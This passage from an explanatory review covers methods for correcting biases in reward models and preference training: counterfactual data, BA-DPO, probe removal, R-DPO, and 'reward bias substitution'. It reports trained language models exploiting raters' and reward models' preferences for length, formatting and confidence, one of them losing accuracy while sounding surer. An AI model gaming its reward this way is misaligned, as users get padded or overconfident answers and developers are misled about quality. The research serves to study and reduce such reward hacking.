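Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by training them on more rewritten responses. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the one people had rejected, and trained the model to keep scoring that response lower. The method needs no new raters, and 500 to 1,000 examples per feature were enough to change the scores.

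After this training, the reward models favoured jargon about as often as people did. They favoured the longer version roughly 45% of the time, down about 15 percentage points, but did not get much better at predicting which long responses people liked. The share of pairs on which they disagreed with people fell by only 3.4 points, a change that could easily be chance.

The correction slightly increased disagreement for lists and flattery, which the models had not favoured more than people did in the first place. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed for any of the features.

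#### Adjusting for the raters' bias

BA-DPO adds the bias term from Ferrara and colleagues' model of raters to the DPO formula. If that term is 0.8 for length, an untrained model learns with a weight of 0.31 from each choice of the longer response and 0.69 from each choice of the shorter one. Raters with this bias would choose the longer of two equally good responses 69% of the time, so the two effects cancel.

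BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused on the simulated raters. On MultiPref, which used human raters, it removed about half of the added length. It estimated a bias of about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.99 if every extra win for the longer response counted as bias.

Estimating a separate bias for each rater produced almost the same language model as estimating one for everybody. The separate estimates correlated with the simulated raters' individual biases at 0.95 and 0.98, so a developer could use them to find raters worth checking. But the language model isn't given the rater's identity, so only the average bias affects what it learns.

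The choices can't show how much of that average is bias, so by default Ferrara and colleagues keep the rate of long responses close to the starting model's. The developer can set a target instead.

A fixed correction for length is too small where raters ignored the content. In the earlier medicine example, correcting for a length bias of 0.62 would raise the margin against the dangerous longer answer from 0.81 to only 1.43, when the true margin is 4.6.

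#### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues modify the reward model's internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers from which it calculates the score. They averaged these representations separately for padded and concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents length, called a probe. The method removes the part of each representation that lies along this direction before the model calculates the score.

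This narrowed the gap between long and short answers both in the older model that rewarded length and in the newer ones that penalized it. The older model's correlation between length and score on a separate test fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while its average accuracy on that test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

In another test, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The correction improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models, and average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The accuracy gain is small, but the correction at least did not favor shorter responses at the expense of accuracy.

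The same technique worked for hedging and for the position of an answer in a list, but not for agreement with the user. Removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to side with users who were right. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent agreement and useful information in overlapping ways, which a single direction can't separate.

### When the longer answer is better

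Suppose every rater reads carefully and chooses the longer response 65% of the time because it usually includes something useful that the shorter one lacks. A developer who treats the resulting margin of 0.62 as bias and removes it will train a model to ignore an improvement that the raters noticed.

Fein and colleagues cite two studies that bear on this risk. One argues that the preference for length should be explained by a response's desirability and information density, not merely as a spurious correlation. The other found that existing corrections often go too far and make the trained model worse. The newer reward models that scored short wrong answers above long correct ones fit the second finding.

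Another correction, R-DPO, subtracts a fixed amount for every token. In Ferrara and colleagues' test on MultiPref, it removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, more than BA-DPO did. But the resulting model predicted people's choices less accurately when the responses differed substantially in length than when they didn't, a sign that it had begun to favour shorter responses. Ferrara and colleagues point out that length has no natural target, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

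### When one bias replaces another

A length penalty leaves the reward model's other cues unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues call the result "reward bias substitution", in which training stops exploiting one bias and exploits a related one more. They trained a small Llama model with a newer reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, repeating each setting four times.

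| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended trivia accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The largest penalty shortened responses by a sixth, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and the model became slightly more confident in its answers. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be brief drops hedges first, because hedges add words and reward models favour confident answers.

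The experiment shows the harm more clearly than its cause. Confidence rose by only four points, which seems too little to account for the whole loss of accuracy, and the researchers didn't test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in these responses. The estimate of 41% is also uncertain (95% interval 29% to 52%), and the result comes from one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

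Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift with a different feature. At its published strength, R-DPO cut average responses on MultiPref to 138 tokens, but the share with headings, lists or other formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Raters in MultiPref favoured formatting about as strongly as length, so after the length correction the model could still exploit their preference for formatting.

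A developer who tests the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses may not notice either shift. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the same reward model with the same correction can lead to success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the language model it trains, even though its scores on the fixed test are identical in each case. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, because the trained model may write responses unlike those in the test.

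They propose using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to pick the best of many responses from each, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and the published results were not enough to show that any of them had removed a bias without strengthening another. Five had made the responses worse in at least one setting. Even the proposed test cannot rule out a shift to features it doesn't measure.
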